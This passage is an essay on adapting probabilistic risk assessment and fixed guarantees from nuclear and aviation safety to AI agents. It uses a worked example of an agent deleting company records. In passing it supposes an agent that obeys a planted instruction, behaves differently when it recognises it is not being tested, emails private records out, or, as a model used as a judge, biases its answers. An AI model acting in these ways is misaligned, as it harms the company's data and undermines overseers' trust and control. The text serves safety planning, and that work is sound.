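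In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and to send out copies only with the reviewers' report attached. But it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, including for comparing alternative designs.

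George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later became a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defended this middle position in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argued that decisions should be "risk-informed", with a carefully reviewed assessment as one input among several, rather than "risk-based". He thought the method's great strength was letting people examine thousands of accident paths together and rank them. He also listed what assessments handled poorly or not at all, including software failures, human errors during accidents, and an organisation's safety culture. The Commission likewise says that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

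Comparisons between options can be more reliable than totals. If the company's estimate of propensity is ten times too low, its estimate of expected losses is ten times too low for every option, and the ranking doesn't change. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several risk models. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same defence would reduce it most.

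An omitted path can still distort a comparison between changes. Including the migration accident would add 0.2 losses a year to the company's 0.104. Removing unneeded credentials would then reduce the total from 0.304 to 0.21, a fall of 31% instead of 90%, because sessions that clean up the database would keep their credentials. Better backups would reduce the total by only 27%, because the backup system skips temporary tables. Removing credentials would still rank ahead of better backups, but even both changes together would leave the company far above its limit.

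Misuse of the method may be a greater danger with agents than with reactors, because the people who sell or deploy an agent often choose the inputs and no regulator checks them. Jackson and colleagues also warn that language models used in place of human experts might share the weaknesses of the system they are judging, and that a capable model might bias its answers. Apostolakis's defence depends on review by people who can reject an assessment, and a company lacks that protection if it lets the agent's project team both write and approve the assessment.

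### Fixed guarantees alongside estimates

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates with fixed requirements. A reactor's designers must show that the plant can survive a major pipe break even if the most important safety system fails at the same moment. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst point of take-off. Engineers have to meet these requirements however improbable the event is, and a low probability elsewhere can't make up for failing one.

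Touzet and colleagues propose the same combination for advanced AI. Developers would estimate the overall risk, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. For the worst outcomes, developers would also have to provide guarantees. But developers train a model instead of specifying its internal workings, so they have no design from which to prove what it won't do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe. Nobody can yet offer such a proof for the large models behind today's agents.

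A company can still get useful guarantees from the systems around the agent. It could require that no credential available to an agent can delete a backup, and have a separate program check this whenever the settings change. It could also adapt the reactor test by assuming that the agent issues the deletion, the guardrail and the reviewer both allow it, and the newest backup is unreadable. The design fails if the company can't restore the records within a week. This test requires no estimate of propensity, and its result is the same whether the agent misread a request, obeyed a planted instruction or recognised that nobody was testing it.

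Such guarantees hold only while their assumptions do. The rule about credentials would not prevent the migration accident, because there was no backup to protect. Guarantees are also harder to find for harm that nobody can undo. If an agent emails private records to a stranger, no backup will help, so the company would have to keep the agent away from either the records or outside email, which could make the agent much less useful.

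Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest relying less on probabilities from the start. They think probabilistic assessment works poorly when nobody can list the possible outcomes, particularly against opponents who adapt. They recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some make a system sturdier through measures such as adding safety margins or keeping important parts separate. Others help people detect trouble early, mislead an attacker, or release a product in stages. The catalogue also includes event trees, which analysts can use without numbers to look for accident paths. Lewis and colleagues had similarly advised analysts with too little data to map the accident paths without feeling pressure to quantify each one.

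The evidence for the catalogue is limited so far. In one trial, reviewers compared it with an existing AI system that sometimes gave false answers. They judged 15% of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or adopted another 31%. The trial counted the ideas the catalogue produced but didn't measure how much safer they made the system.

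A company using strategies without numbers also can't tell when it has done enough, or which of two expensive safeguards to buy. Gutfraind and Bier accept this and expect people to move towards probabilities as data accumulate. The company could start holding deleted tables for 30 days now, before it has reliable figures, and use a year of logged attempts to decide whether to keep its reviewers.
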